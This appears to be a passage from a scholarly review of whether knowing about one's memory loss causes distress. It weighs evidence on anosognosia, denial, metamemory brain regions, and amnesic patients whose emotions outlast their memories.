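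Bhome, McWilliams and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognition in functional cognitive disorder*, tested whether patients with this disorder misjudge each act of remembering or only their memory in general. Eighteen patients looked at a set of items for two seconds, chose which of two items had been in it, and rated their confidence. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as healthy people's did. On a questionnaire, though, they rated their memory far below the normal level. About four in five had scores in the depressed range, and the more depressed patients rated their memory lower still. Being able to tell when their memory had worked did not seem to improve their general opinion of it.

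Teodoro, Koreki and colleagues, in *Functional Cognitive Disorder affects reaction time, subjective mental effort and global metacognition*, found a similar mismatch. Their 19 patients rated their memory much lower than 23 healthy people did, but were about as accurate on a test of attention. Twelve of the 19 patients and 13 of the 23 healthy people correctly reported at the end how many occasional high-pitched sounds they had been asked to count during the test. The patients were also more depressed and anxious, even though the researchers had excluded anyone with a high depression score.

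These patients may have some memory loss. Pennington, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive Performance on Memory and Visuospatial Tasks in Functional Cognitive Disorder*, gave 20 of them a word-recognition test. The patients got 64% of the answers right, compared with 71% for healthy people, and did no better than people with mild cognitive impairment from neurodegenerative disease. Bhome and colleagues could not have seen such a difference, because their computer adjusted the difficulty until each person was right about 70% of the time.

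Still, people with the disorder can be very distressed about memory loss that is slight or absent. This counts against the idea that distress comes only from the loss itself. It is less of a problem for the view that knowledge of the loss causes distress, if "knowledge" includes sincere belief. A person who wrongly believes they are developing dementia may be as frightened as someone who is right.

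The disorder doesn't show that low mood came first, either. Ball and colleagues' diagnostic criteria require that the symptoms cause significant distress or impairment, or warrant a medical evaluation. Clinics will therefore mostly see people who are both convinced that their memory is failing and upset, whichever came first. A better test is to change the belief and see what happens to the distress. According to Mavroudis and colleagues, small observational studies suggest that patients become less distressed when clinicians teach them that their symptoms are functional rather than degenerative, but there are no controlled trials yet. If trials confirm this, the belief must be causing some of the distress, even in patients whose low mood led to the belief.

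### The idea of denial

The neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word anosognosia in 1914 for patients who did not know they were paralysed on one side. In *Denial of Illness* (1955), Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued that brain damage was only part of the explanation for such cases. They thought denial protected patients from something they could not face, and that a patient's personality before the illness helped determine whether they denied it.

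The Italian neurologist Guido Gainotti studied this in 1975 in people with early dementia. According to Prigatano, Russell and Meites (2024), in *Studying lack of awareness of cognitive decline in neurodegenerative diseases*, he found that denial of memory problems was not strongly related to how bad the patients' memories were. Denial was more common in people who had tended to regard illness as an imperfection, in the highest social classes, and in Swiss patients than in Italian ones. A later study by Mograbi and colleagues found that 81% of people with dementia in India, 72% in Latin America and 64% in China were unaware of their memory impairment. Unawareness was more common among the most educated.

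People with more education may base more of their self-respect on their minds, and so have more reason to deny that their minds are failing. But these differences could also arise without denial. People in different countries may disagree about how much forgetting is normal in old age, or about what one should admit to a stranger. And Zilli and Damasceno (2007), in *Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, found no correlation between education and scores on a scale of illness denial among 21 Brazilian patients with Alzheimer's disease.

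The argument from denial is compatible with the view that knowing about the loss is distressing, since nobody would need to deny a loss that was painless to acknowledge. The two views differ about the people who report no loss. If only knowledge matters, those people are calm because they don't know of anything to be upset about. If many of them are in denial, some at least suspect the truth, and they should be tense when the subject comes up. The loss should also be especially threatening to them, and what they admit should depend on who is asking.

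Some evidence supports the last of these predictions. Ansell (2003), in *Anosognosia in Older People with Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease*, cites a study by Weinstein and two colleagues in which some patients denied problems in a clinical interview but freely admitted them elsewhere. Homecare workers quoted in *Care challenges related to lack of awareness in people with dementia* often met denial, but also noticed people using calendars and memory aids. People who set up their own reminders presumably expect to forget, though a relative may have set up some of these aids.

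### Telling denial from anosognosia

Most awareness questionnaires cannot detect denial, because a person who will not admit a problem gives the same answers as one who does not know about it. Prigatano and colleagues illustrate this with two people who had mild cognitive impairment and said their memory was normal for their age.

| | Man, 72 | Woman, 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed recall of stories (out of 39) | 0 | 2 |
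| Own rating of everyday competence (out of 150) | 128 | 131 |
| Spouse's rating of the same (out of 150) | 98 | 119 |
| Anxiety or anger when discussing difficulties, rated by spouse (out of 10) | 2 | 8 |

During the examination, neither patient seemed worried or defensive, and both dismissed their poor results as normal for their age. Afterwards, the woman admitted that she had known about her memory problems and had denied them out of anxiety. The man kept saying that nothing was wrong and seemed puzzled about why he needed the tests. He also did much worse than the woman on tests of mental flexibility, which suggests that his brain damage had affected more than memory.

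From these cases, Prigatano and colleagues propose a short screening test for denial. A relative or clinician rates how anxious or angry the person becomes when discussing their limitations, whether they can tell when they have upset somebody, and how actively they resist feedback. The second item is included because people with anosognosia often cannot tell. High scores on at least two of the three items suggest denial. Nobody has yet validated the scale, and it rests largely on a comparison of two patients.

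Observing how patients react also cannot establish whether they are in denial or have anosognosia. A man with anosognosia, who sincerely believes that his memory is fine, may well become angry if his wife corrects him all day and then takes away the car keys. A person whose denial works perfectly might show no strain at all.

The group studies of anxiety give the argument little support. If denial were common, many people who acknowledged few memory problems should have been anxious, but the studies found them less anxious than others. Some may have been denying their anxiety along with their memory loss. Still, it seems unlikely that frightened people in denial make up a large share of those unaware of their memory loss.

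How people respond to evidence of their memory failures may tell us more. Someone in denial should resist the evidence and become franker when they feel safe. The woman's admission fits this, though Prigatano and colleagues do not report what prompted it. Someone with anosognosia has no reason to resist, but may be unable to retain what they learn. Ansell had people with early Alzheimer's disease predict how many words they would remember, then try to recall them, over several trials. Many became more aware of their poor memory, and not only on that task. The improvement was still there 20 minutes later, but Ansell found signs that it would have faded after a longer delay. These patients accepted the evidence but seemed likely to forget it, which looks much more like a failure to store the information than a wish to avoid it.

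Anosognosia should also depend on the brain damage, whereas denial should depend on what the person has to lose. Unawareness does become more common as Alzheimer's disease advances, and imaging studies have linked it to particular brain regions. Prigatano and colleagues point out that its correlations with measures of brain disease are only mild to moderate, and suggest that some patients in these studies were in denial rather than anosognosic. Excluding those patients might strengthen the correlations, but imprecise measures of awareness would also weaken them, even if no patients were in denial.

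## The view that the same brain damage removes both awareness and concern

A hypothetical man with Alzheimer's disease tells his doctor that his memory is fine. He isn't worried about it, but his wife says he no longer worries about anything. He has given up his garden, and he barely reacted when his brother went into hospital. The disease may have damaged both the brain systems he would need to notice his mistakes and those he would need to care about them. In that case, not knowing that his memory is failing may not be the reason he is calm, and he might stay calm even if his wife convinced him that it was poor.

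On this view, awareness and distress decline together because they depend on the same parts of the brain, or on neighbouring parts that the same disease tends to damage. Unaware patients would then be less depressed than others even if being unaware did nothing to protect them. If the view is right, unaware patients should be emotionally flat about most things, not only about their memory. People whose damage has spared these parts of the brain should know about their memory loss and be upset by it.

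### Apathy

Apathy is a reduction in motivation, interest and emotional response. It can look like depression, because people with either may stop seeing friends or give up hobbies, but an apathetic person is not necessarily sad. In *Functional Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer’s Disease*, Mondragón, Maurits and De Deyn (2019) cite studies linking anosognosia to apathy in Alzheimer's disease and warn that the two can be hard to tell apart. The Dutch study of nursing-home residents with Korsakoff's syndrome also found that awareness was related to apathy, but not reliably to low mood or anxiety.

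In a 2010 follow-up study of people with Alzheimer's disease, the psychiatrist Sergio Starkstein and his colleagues found that anosognosia at the first assessment predicted greater apathy later. This makes it less likely that patients seem unaware only because they have stopped caring enough to think about their memory, since apathy should then come first. The disease may instead reach the systems for monitoring before those for motivation. Or unawareness may itself lead to apathy, for instance because relatives take over tasks that the patient does badly but insists on doing, leaving the patient with little to do. A follow-up study like this can't separate these explanations.

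The evidence is weaker that apathy also explains why unaware patients are calm. In the IDEAL study, people with low awareness were more optimistic and more satisfied with their lives than people with high awareness. If brain damage had simply dulled their emotions, they should have been indifferent rather than cheerful, although an indifferent person might still choose favourable answers on a questionnaire. Among the Korsakoff residents, low mood and anxiety were least common in the most aware, so whatever had reduced the other residents' awareness had not made them calmer.

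### How the brain registers a mistake

The anterior cingulate cortex, a strip of tissue towards the front of each hemisphere's inner surface, is the most likely place for damage to affect both awareness and concern. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) reviews evidence that it becomes more active when a task prompts two conflicting responses. So does the insula, a fold of cortex that is also involved in pain and emotion. According to one influential theory, the anterior cingulate then recruits the outer part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the person responds more carefully. Someone who lost this system might neither notice mistakes nor feel uncomfortable about them.

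However, the brain can register a mistake without the person knowing. Fleming and Dolan describe skilled typists who adjusted their typing slightly after errors they had not noticed, yet accepted the blame for errors that the experimenters had secretly put on the screen. They also describe a patient with a large lesion in the left prefrontal cortex who did the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The patient adjusted normally to the harder items but could not report any change in effort. The researchers suggested that the intact right anterior cingulate was still monitoring the task, and that the damaged prefrontal cortex would normally have produced the feeling of effort.

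Similarly, early in Alzheimer's disease, the brain may detect errors without the person becoming aware of them. When people make an error, scalp electrodes pick up an early response called the error-related negativity and a later one called the error positivity, which researchers link to consciously noticing the error. Tsouvala, Moraitou and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer’s Disease Spectrum*, cite a study in which people who later progressed to Alzheimer's disease had a reduced late response but a relatively normal early one. This complicates the idea that awareness and concern disappear together, because an early signal that survives might still cause an emotional reaction.

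A 2011 study by Martina Amanzio and colleagues provides more direct evidence about the anterior cingulate. They scanned 29 people with Alzheimer's disease, 14 with anosognosia and 15 without, during a task that required responding to some items and holding back on others. The two groups had almost the same average score on a general test of cognition. The unaware patients had less activity in the right anterior cingulate, as would be expected if they were worse at monitoring their responses. But they also had less activity in parts of the temporal lobes, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, so the difference wasn't specific to the anterior cingulate. The study also doesn't establish that these patients cared less about their mistakes.

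### Which damage impairs metamemory

Studies of people with localized brain damage give a better idea of which regions metamemory depends on. In 1986 the psychologists Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire compared the feeling-of-knowing judgements of people with Korsakoff's syndrome with those of people with amnesia from other causes. Fleming and Dolan report that the two groups did equally well on the recognition test, but the Korsakoff patients predicted their performance less accurately.

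Amnesia alone therefore can't explain why the Korsakoff patients judged their memories poorly. These patients probably had damage that the other patients did not. Korsakoff's syndrome shrinks the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, and the thalamus, which is strongly connected to the prefrontal cortex. Later studies found that people with frontal lobe damage could be poor at judging their own memory even without amnesia.

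David Schnyer and colleagues narrowed down the location by comparing where patients' frontal lesions overlapped. Damage to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobe, was associated with inaccurate feeling-of-knowing judgements. These patients also had poorer memory, but not by enough to explain their inaccurate predictions. They could still judge how likely an answer they had just given was to be right. Fleming and Dolan describe the same combination in patients with damage around the upper part of the anterior cingulate, who recognised as much as healthy controls did.

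A person with this combination might correctly doubt an answer they had just given, yet feel sure they would remember tomorrow's appointment and so not write it down. In another study, damage to the outer part of the frontal lobe had the opposite effect, mostly impairing confidence in answers already given. Fleming and Dolan therefore suggested that people use the inner part of the prefrontal cortex to predict their performance and the outer part to judge it afterwards.

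Later evidence fits this scheme less neatly. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested seven people with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex (the very front of the brain), 11 with damage to the temporal lobe, and 19 healthy people. All the patients had had surgery for tumours or epilepsy at least six months earlier. In the memory task, participants studied 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then picked the studied word from each of a series of pairs and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. In the perception task, they saw two circles for less than a second, chose the one with more dots, and again rated their confidence. Each task had 200 trials.

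The researchers needed a score that would not make people with poor memories look unaware just because they made more mistakes. They started with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a person can tell the right option from the wrong one. From the confidence ratings they then calculated a second value, meta-d′. This is the d′ at which a person with ideal self-knowledge would separate their right and wrong answers as well as the participant did. Dividing the two gives

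metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ ÷ d′.

Suppose someone's answers give a d′ of 1.2, but their confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as expected from a d′ of 0.6. Their efficiency is 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5, so their confidence tracks their accuracy much less closely than their answers would allow. The ideal score is 1, whether the person's memory is good or bad.

| Average efficiency | Anterior prefrontal damage (7 people) | Temporal lobe damage (11 people) | Healthy (19 people) |
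|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| Perception | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The patients with prefrontal damage were much worse than healthy people at judging their own perception, but about as good at judging their memory. Their average confidence was normal on both tasks, but on the perception task, their confidence on each trial was a poorer guide to whether they were right. This counts against the idea that a single frontal system monitors every ability. Judging one's memory may depend more on the parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. Fleming and colleagues cite evidence that parietal damage can change people's confidence in their memories without making the memories worse.

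The patients with temporal lobe damage are the most relevant to amnesia. They did worse than healthy people on a separate test of delayed recall, averaging 80 against 99 on a scale where 100 is normal for their age, but they were not reliably worse at judging their own memory. However, they were not severely amnesic, and they scored about as well as the other groups on the recognition task. With 11 of these patients, the study could also have missed a modest impairment in this ability. The prefrontal result is even less certain, because there were only seven patients and their damage often extended beyond the anterior prefrontal cortex.

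It seems that people can lose their memory without losing the ability to judge it, and the reverse. The view that knowledge of memory loss causes distress relies on comparing aware and unaware patients, but matching them on memory scores doesn't isolate the effect of that knowledge. The patients probably differ in other ways too, because the unaware patient may have extra damage, which could also have changed their emotions.

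Someone with good metamemory may still be unaware of their amnesia. For example, they may accurately predict which of 20 words they will recognise but not know that they have forgotten the past year.

### General unawareness and loss of access

The view also depends on how much of a person's self-monitoring has failed. Around 1990 the psychologist Daniel Schacter proposed that separate systems for memory, perception, language and other abilities pass information to a general system for conscious awareness. If disease damages the general system, the person may be unaware of many kinds of impairment. If it only cuts off information from one system, the person loses conscious access to that information but not to other information. For example, a woman might know that her hand is weak without knowing that her memory is poor.

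If unawareness usually comes from damage to a general system, the same damage could plausibly blunt a patient's emotions. There is less reason to expect this if unawareness comes from losing access to information about memory. The woman could then still grieve a death or worry about her weak hand, and her ignorance of the memory loss would better explain why it doesn't worry her.

Bastin and colleagues provide some evidence that the failure is local in early Alzheimer's disease. They tested 44 people with mild cognitive impairment, 23 of whom developed Alzheimer's disease within four years. Participants did the feeling-of-knowing task with word pairs they had just studied and another based on general knowledge. In the second task, they read definitions, tried to produce the words defined, and predicted whether they would recognise the words they couldn't produce. The table gives the average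 Hamann coefficient for each group, where zero is chance level.

| | Later developed Alzheimer's disease (23 people) | Still had mild cognitive impairment (21 people) | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words just studied | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| General knowledge | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The people who later developed Alzheimer's disease did no better than chance at predicting whether they would recognise words they had just studied. When they said they would recognise a word, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 74% for healthy people. But they predicted about as well as the others on the general-knowledge task, and were the only group to do reliably better than chance on it, so they had evidently not lost the ability to judge what they knew in general.

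There are two reasons to doubt the finding about newly studied words. Only the people who later developed Alzheimer's disease predicted their recognition no better than chance, but the difference between the three groups' coefficients was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The comparison also doesn't account for differences in memory performance, as Fleming's efficiency score was designed to do. These patients recognised about 10 of the 20 studied words, compared with 16 for healthy people. Someone who predicts out of habit that they will recognise most words will be wrong more often if their memory is worse. The patients' poor predictions could therefore reflect an outdated belief that their memory is good, rather than an inability to judge each word.

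The study provides little evidence about mood. No measure of awareness was reliably related to depression, but the researchers had excluded anyone with more than mild symptoms. The paper is also inconsistent about which group was most depressed. In the text, the people who later developed Alzheimer's disease have the highest depression scores, but in the table they have the lowest.

Patients' brain activity when judging themselves and others also suggests that unawareness can be selective. Mondragón and colleagues describe a study by Giovanna Zamboni and co-workers of 17 people with Alzheimer's disease, 17 with mild cognitive impairment and 17 healthy people. When the Alzheimer's patients judged their own traits, they had less activity than the other groups in the inner part of the prefrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. This difference did not appear when they judged someone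 else, whereas a general failure of judgement should have affected both.

But unawareness seems to broaden as the disease advances. Tsouvala and colleagues cite research in which people with Alzheimer's dementia overestimated several of their abilities, and the gap between their ratings and their relatives' was largest for planning and self-control, not memory. If unawareness starts with memory and spreads, ignorance of the memory loss may explain much of the calm early in the disease, and blunted emotion may matter more later. Researchers could test this by following the same people over time and measuring their awareness and their emotional reactions to things unrelated to memory.

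### Brain scans in Alzheimer's disease

Scans of people with Alzheimer's disease have implicated too many regions to be much help in deciding which systems fail. Hallam and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of anosognosia or metacognition, which together implicated 42 regions. Only eight of these appeared in at least two studies of brain structure and at least two of blood flow, metabolism or activity. The table gives the number of results for four of the eight.

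| Region | Results from brain structure | Results from brain function |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior frontal gyrus (lower outer frontal lobe) | 2 | 7 |
| Anterior cingulate | 3 | 5 |
| Medial temporal lobe, including the hippocampus | 2 | 4 |
| Posterior cingulate | 2 | 3 |

In nearly all of these results, patients with poorer awareness had less tissue or less activity. The posterior cingulate, further back on the inner surface of the brain, is an exception. Two of its three functional results came from the same 23 patients, scanned in two ways. In the third, by contrast, less aware patients had more blood flow.

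These counts do not show how strongly each region is related to awareness. More than half of the structural studies examined only regions chosen in advance, so a region could score highly partly because researchers examined it more often. The 32 studies also used 17 different measures of awareness. Of the nine structural studies that measured anosognosia, five reported no significant association with any region. The anterior cingulate's high score gives some support to the view that one kind of damage removes both awareness and concern, but it is not strong evidence.

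Findings also vary with the type of scan. Mondragón and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of brain function and found that measurements of blood flow mostly linked anosognosia to the frontal lobes. In measurements of glucose use, early anosognosia went with reduced metabolism in the posterior cingulate and the neighbouring precuneus, and the frontal lobes became involved later. Tsouvala and colleagues, whose review covers studies up to 2026, describe a shift from the hippocampus in mild cognitive impairment to the anterior and middle cingulate in dementia. The two reviews differ on which region is affected first, but both place most of the frontal damage later. If frontal damage is what blunts concern, people who become unaware early in the disease should usually still be able to worry.

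People with damage to the hippocampus can apparently still judge their memory, which is a further difficulty for this view. Tondelli and colleagues nevertheless found that poorer awareness went with a smaller right hippocampus on all three of their measures, regardless of age and general cognitive ability. One explanation, based on the Cognitive Awareness Model, is that if hippocampal damage disrupts storage, patients might judge each answer well enough in the moment but keep an old belief that their memory is good. Other researchers found no difference in cortical thickness between aware and unaware patients, so structural damage may not explain every case.

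Many recent studies have measured connectivity, or how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. They have focused mostly on the default mode network, which is active when people rest or think about themselves and includes the posterior cingulate and the inner part of the prefrontal cortex. Several studies found that less aware patients had weaker connections within this network or between it and memory regions. But in a study by Manuela Berlingeri and colleagues of ten patients with anosognosia and eight without, the severity of anosognosia was unrelated to connectivity within the network. More severe anosognosia was associated with weaker connections between other temporal regions, the hippocampus and the insula.

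Changes in connectivity over time are also hard to interpret. Tsouvala and colleagues cite a study of people with memory-related mild cognitive impairment in which some connections weakened in the aware patients but strengthened in the unaware ones. Stronger connections might mean that the brain was compensating for damage, or that its activity had become less specialised. Because researchers can offer either explanation after seeing the result, connectivity findings give only weak support to any theory of anosognosia.

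Another study by Tondelli's group found stronger connections within the salience network in people with impaired awareness. This network, which includes the anterior cingulate and insula, helps to pick out events that matter to a person, so one might expect its connections to be weaker if unaware patients had lost their capacity for concern. The finding does not prove that their emotions were intact, because stronger connections are not necessarily better.

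It is also unclear whether any of these changes cause unawareness. Alzheimer's disease damages many regions at once, so a region may shrink alongside the loss of awareness without contributing to it. In *Modulating the default mode network with deep TMS*, Bellaali, Sulcova and colleagues (2026) tried to change brain activity directly by applying magnetic pulses over the right posterior cingulate of 12 healthy young adults, who received a sham treatment on another day. About 15 minutes after the real pulses, the region's connections with several parts of the default mode network were weaker than after the sham. They did not test whether this made anyone less aware of their own abilities. Fleming and Dolan describe an earlier experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the outer prefrontal cortex made people worse at judging their performance, but on a visual task rather than a memory test.

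### Comparing frontal and hippocampal damage

Comparing people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to people with damage to the hippocampus would test the view more directly. Schnyer's results suggest that the first group may be poor at predicting their own memory. They also seem less prone to depression, as Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported in 2008 that people with damage to this region on both sides of the brain had unusually low levels of it. People with hippocampal damage have a severe memory problem but may still be able to judge it and be upset by it, so if the view is right, they should be more distressed than the first group.

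In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that five men with hippocampal damage reacted differently to emotional decisions than 11 healthy men did. An autoimmune inflammation of the brain had left the patients with poor recall. On average, their left hippocampus was 17% smaller than the healthy men's and their right hippocampus 12% smaller. The researchers found no reliable loss elsewhere in the brain, which makes these patients unusually good cases for testing the effects of hippocampal damage alone.

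The men read 50 short scenarios and decided what they would do. In one, a submarine is running out of oxygen, and the captain can save the crew only by shooting an injured man who is going to die anyway. The patients approved of such killings less often than the healthy men did. Skin conductance measurements showed that they also sweated slightly more during the task, which is a sign of emotional arousal. They said they had decided by emotional instinct. People with ventromedial damage tend to do the reverse, approving of more killings and showing weaker skin responses.

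McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, describe a similar contrast in a gambling task. Participants repeatedly drew cards from decks that won or lost them different amounts of money in the long run. Neither patient group learned to prefer the better decks, but people with hippocampal damage had strong skin responses before and after drawing a card, while people with ventromedial damage had hardly any. The hippocampal patients were evidently not indifferent to how the game was going.

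These results support part of the view, since frontal damage can reduce emotional reactions and hippocampal damage does not necessarily do so. But people who react less to a gamble or a moral dilemma are not necessarily calm, and may still lose their temper often. Relatives of people with ventromedial damage describe them as more irritable, with emotions that don't suit the situation, whereas relatives of hippocampal patients describe them as withdrawn and easily overwhelmed.

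Contrary to the prediction, the five men with hippocampal damage, who had impaired memory but intact emotions, were not noticeably more anxious or depressed than the healthy men. The two groups' average scores on a questionnaire about anxiety and depression were almost identical (p = 0.95). However, five patients are far too few to rule out a difference, and these men had lived with the damage for about seven years on average, which may have given them time to adjust.

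Nobody has yet compared the two groups on both distress and how much they know about their own impairments. The moral and gambling studies did not measure awareness, and the metamemory studies did not measure distress. Researchers could test this view better by giving both groups the same accurate information about their memory, checking that they still remembered it, and then recording how upset they were. If ignorance protects people with frontal damage from distress, the information should upset them. If they have lost the capacity for concern, they should be able to repeat the information without getting upset.

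## The view that distress needs no knowledge of the loss

Feelings may persist without a belief to sustain them. Suppose a woman with amnesia asks her daughter the same question for the sixth time, and the daughter snaps at her. Ten minutes later the woman has forgotten the exchange but may still feel hurt. If she has no idea that her memory is poor, knowing about the loss can't have upset her. Her amnesia still contributed, because without it she wouldn't have kept asking.

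Someone with severe amnesia could have many such moments in a day. They might not recognise the room they are in, or might mistake their regular carer for a stranger. On this view, amnesia can distress people with anosognosia too, even if they never realise that their memory is impaired. How others treat them would then matter more than what anyone tells them about their memory.

The view depends on feelings being able to outlast the memory of what caused them. The best-known test of this used films.

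### The Iowa film experiment

In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) studied five people at the University of Iowa who had severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The patients watched sad film clips on one day and happy ones on another, for about 20 minutes each day. The sad clips included a funeral in *Steel Magnolias* and scenes of dementia in *The Notebook*, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event in people*. Five healthy people watched the same clips for comparison.

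The researchers measured mood four times, on a schedule that NEJM Clinician sets out.

| Time | What the participants did |
|---|---|
| Before the films | Rated their mood |
| 0–5 minutes after | Rated their mood |
| 5–10 minutes after | Took a memory test with questions and pictures |
| 10–20 minutes after | Rated their mood |
| 20–30 minutes after | Rated their mood |

The patients frowned and cried at the sad film clips and laughed at the happy ones. Minutes later, they had forgotten most of what they had seen. Medical Xpress (2010) reports that healthy people recalled about 30 details, while one patient recalled none. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* puts the healthy group's recall at six to eight times the patients', which would mean the patients typically remembered four or five details.

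Their feelings lasted much better, and all five patients still reported the emotion long after the memory test. The clearest case was a woman the researchers called Am1. She cried for several minutes during the sad clips and afterwards could not remember any details of them, but she stayed sad for well over half an hour.

Five patients are very few, but the consistency of the result gives it some weight. All five finished sadder than they started, which would happen only one time in 32 if their ratings had drifted up or down at random. The comparison with healthy people is less secure, because each group had only five members. In that comparison, the patients' sadness outlasted that of the healthy group, but their happiness did not.

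The later ratings are also self-reports. Observers confirmed that the clips had worked by watching the participants' faces during the films, but they could not confirm a feeling reported half an hour later. A healthy person who remembers marking "very sad" 20 minutes ago, and knows that it was only a film, may feel they should now give a lower rating. The patients had no such memory to influence them. This could explain part of the difference between the groups, though it would not explain why the patients were still sadder than before the films.

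Something similar happened to H.M. without any films. *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) describes how he remained uneasy about one of his parents but could not clearly explain why. The unease gradually wore off.

### Why the sadness lasted

Feinstein and his colleagues suggested that the patients stayed sad because they did not know why they were sad. A healthy person who feels sad after watching *Steel Magnolias* can attribute the feeling to the film and move on. A patient who has forgotten the film looks for a cause of the sadness and cannot find one. The search may keep their attention on the feeling or bring other unhappy things to mind.

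One patient, Am2, described something like this in an interview after the experiment: "When I'm feeling really sad, then I have to find out why." She said happy feelings were different because "you just kind of accept them". If happiness prompts no search, that would explain why the patients' sadness lasted longer than other people's but their happiness did not.

Merel Kindt, a psychologist who studies fear memories, found the data strong but was disappointed that the researchers had not tested whether the patients stayed sad longer because they didn't know why they were sad. The researchers could have reminded some of the patients that they had just watched a sad film. If this explanation was right, the reminder should have shortened their sadness.

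Am2's remark also makes the experiment harder to use as evidence for this view. She knew that she sometimes had feelings whose causes she could not recall, which is at least partial insight into her amnesia. A patient with no insight might blame the sadness on the weather or on a nurse and stop searching for its cause. If so, people with anosognosia should recover faster than people like Am2, and partial knowledge of the loss would be helping to prolong the distress.

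Another explanation is that the hippocampus itself helps calm emotions. Feinstein (2012), in *Examination of the limbic system's role in emotional experience*, showed emotional film clips to people with damage to various brain regions and tracked their feelings for three minutes after each clip. While watching, all the groups felt the emotions about as strongly as healthy people did. People with damage limited to the hippocampus then recovered unusually slowly, but so did people with damage limited to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

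Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex does not usually cause severe amnesia, so most of those patients presumably knew what had made them sad. Their slow recovery must have had some other cause, which could also affect people with hippocampal damage. This would fit the suggestion by McCormick and colleagues that people with hippocampal damage tend to score higher on anxiety and depression, although the five men in their own experiment did not. Three minutes is a short time, however, and a search for the cause of the sadness could matter more later, once the patient has completely forgotten the film.

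The patients with ventromedial damage reported normal sadness in response to a sad film, and it took longer than usual to fade. This result fits poorly with the view that the same damage removes both awareness and concern. The weak skin responses that go with this damage might have suggested that the film would affect these patients little.

A feeling does not always outlast the memory of its cause. In Feinstein's 2012 experiments, people with large lesions that included both the medial temporal lobes and the insula returned to their normal mood within 60 seconds of the end of each film. Clive Wearing, whose brain damage was also extensive, could recover quickly from despair when something distracted him. *Amnesia and emotion* describes a severely amnesic man, AC, who reported clearly positive feelings when researchers tried to make him sad, but responded normally when they tried to induce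 other emotions. How long a feeling lasts after its cause is forgotten seems to depend heavily on which other parts of the brain are undamaged.

### Alzheimer's disease and Korsakoff's syndrome

The five Iowa patients had rare injuries, so people with more common kinds of memory loss might not react in the same way. *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease* (Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel, 2014) repeated the experiment with 17 people who had probable Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people of the same age, sex and education. Ten of the patients had very mild dementia and seven had mild, according to Videnscenter for Demens' *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*.

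The films again lasted about 20 minutes, and the memory test came five minutes later. Participants rated their emotions before the films and at three points afterwards. The patients remembered very little of either set of films but went on feeling sad or happy. Sadness lasted longest, for more than 30 minutes, even in patients who had no conscious recollection of the films. Those patients matter most for this view, because someone who remembers even one scene might be sad about it.

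*Alzheimer's Disease Patients Retain Emotions After Memory Loss*, from Alzheimer's News Today, reports that the patients who remembered less also felt the emotion for longer. This could be because people stay sad when they can't find the cause. It could also be because the hippocampus helps to calm emotions, so a patient whose hippocampus had shrunk more would both remember less and recover more slowly.

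*Preserved re-experience of discrete emotions* (2018), a study of Korsakoff's syndrome, casts doubt on whether forgetting prolongs sadness. In it, 20 people with the syndrome and 20 healthy people listened to four stories, each written to evoke anger, fear, sadness or happiness. Most earlier experiments had compared only positive feelings with negative ones. After 30 minutes the patients had forgotten most of the stories, but their emotions were as strong as those of the healthy group, and no stronger. A study with 20 people per group could miss a modest difference, and Korsakoff's syndrome damages different brain regions from those damaged in the Iowa patients, so both results may be right.

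Patients with poor recall in these experiments may still remember something. *Remembering and feeling* (Turnbull, 2018) gives the text of a sad story that researchers told to Korsakoff patients. A sick dog collapses and dies in a park. Its teenage owner has looked after it since his parents died, and he has also lost his brother in a fall from a cliff. Half an hour later, one patient's account began, "The dog died." That patient had forgotten the orphan and the brother but still had a good reason to feel sad. Cues can also bring back more than free recall does. When researchers prompted the amnesic man AC, he could retrieve a substantial amount of information after three weeks.

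### Claparède's pin

In these experiments, the feeling began while the person still knew its cause, and then continued. An older case suggests that something can also trigger a reaction again later in a person who doesn't remember how they acquired it.

Early in the twentieth century, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome as he shook her hand. Later, she was reluctant to shake his hand again, though she did not remember the incident. When he pressed her for a reason, she said that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. She had evidently kept some information about the incident, but it came to her as a general idea about people and not as a memory.

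*The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* explains the case by proposing that an alarming experience leaves separate traces in the hippocampus and the amygdala, a neighbouring structure involved in fear. A person with a damaged hippocampus may lose the memory of the event but keep the learned reaction to it. Kindt found the opposite combination. She taught volunteers to fear pictures of spiders by pairing the pictures with electric shocks, then gave some of them propranolol. Those given the drug still expected a shock when they saw the spider but were no longer afraid of it.

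The reaction may also occur without amnesia. Meudell and Mayes (1981), in *The Claparède phenomenon*, showed a similar effect in healthy people whose memories had weakened. Amnesia may just make it more common by removing many more memories while leaving the reactions in place.

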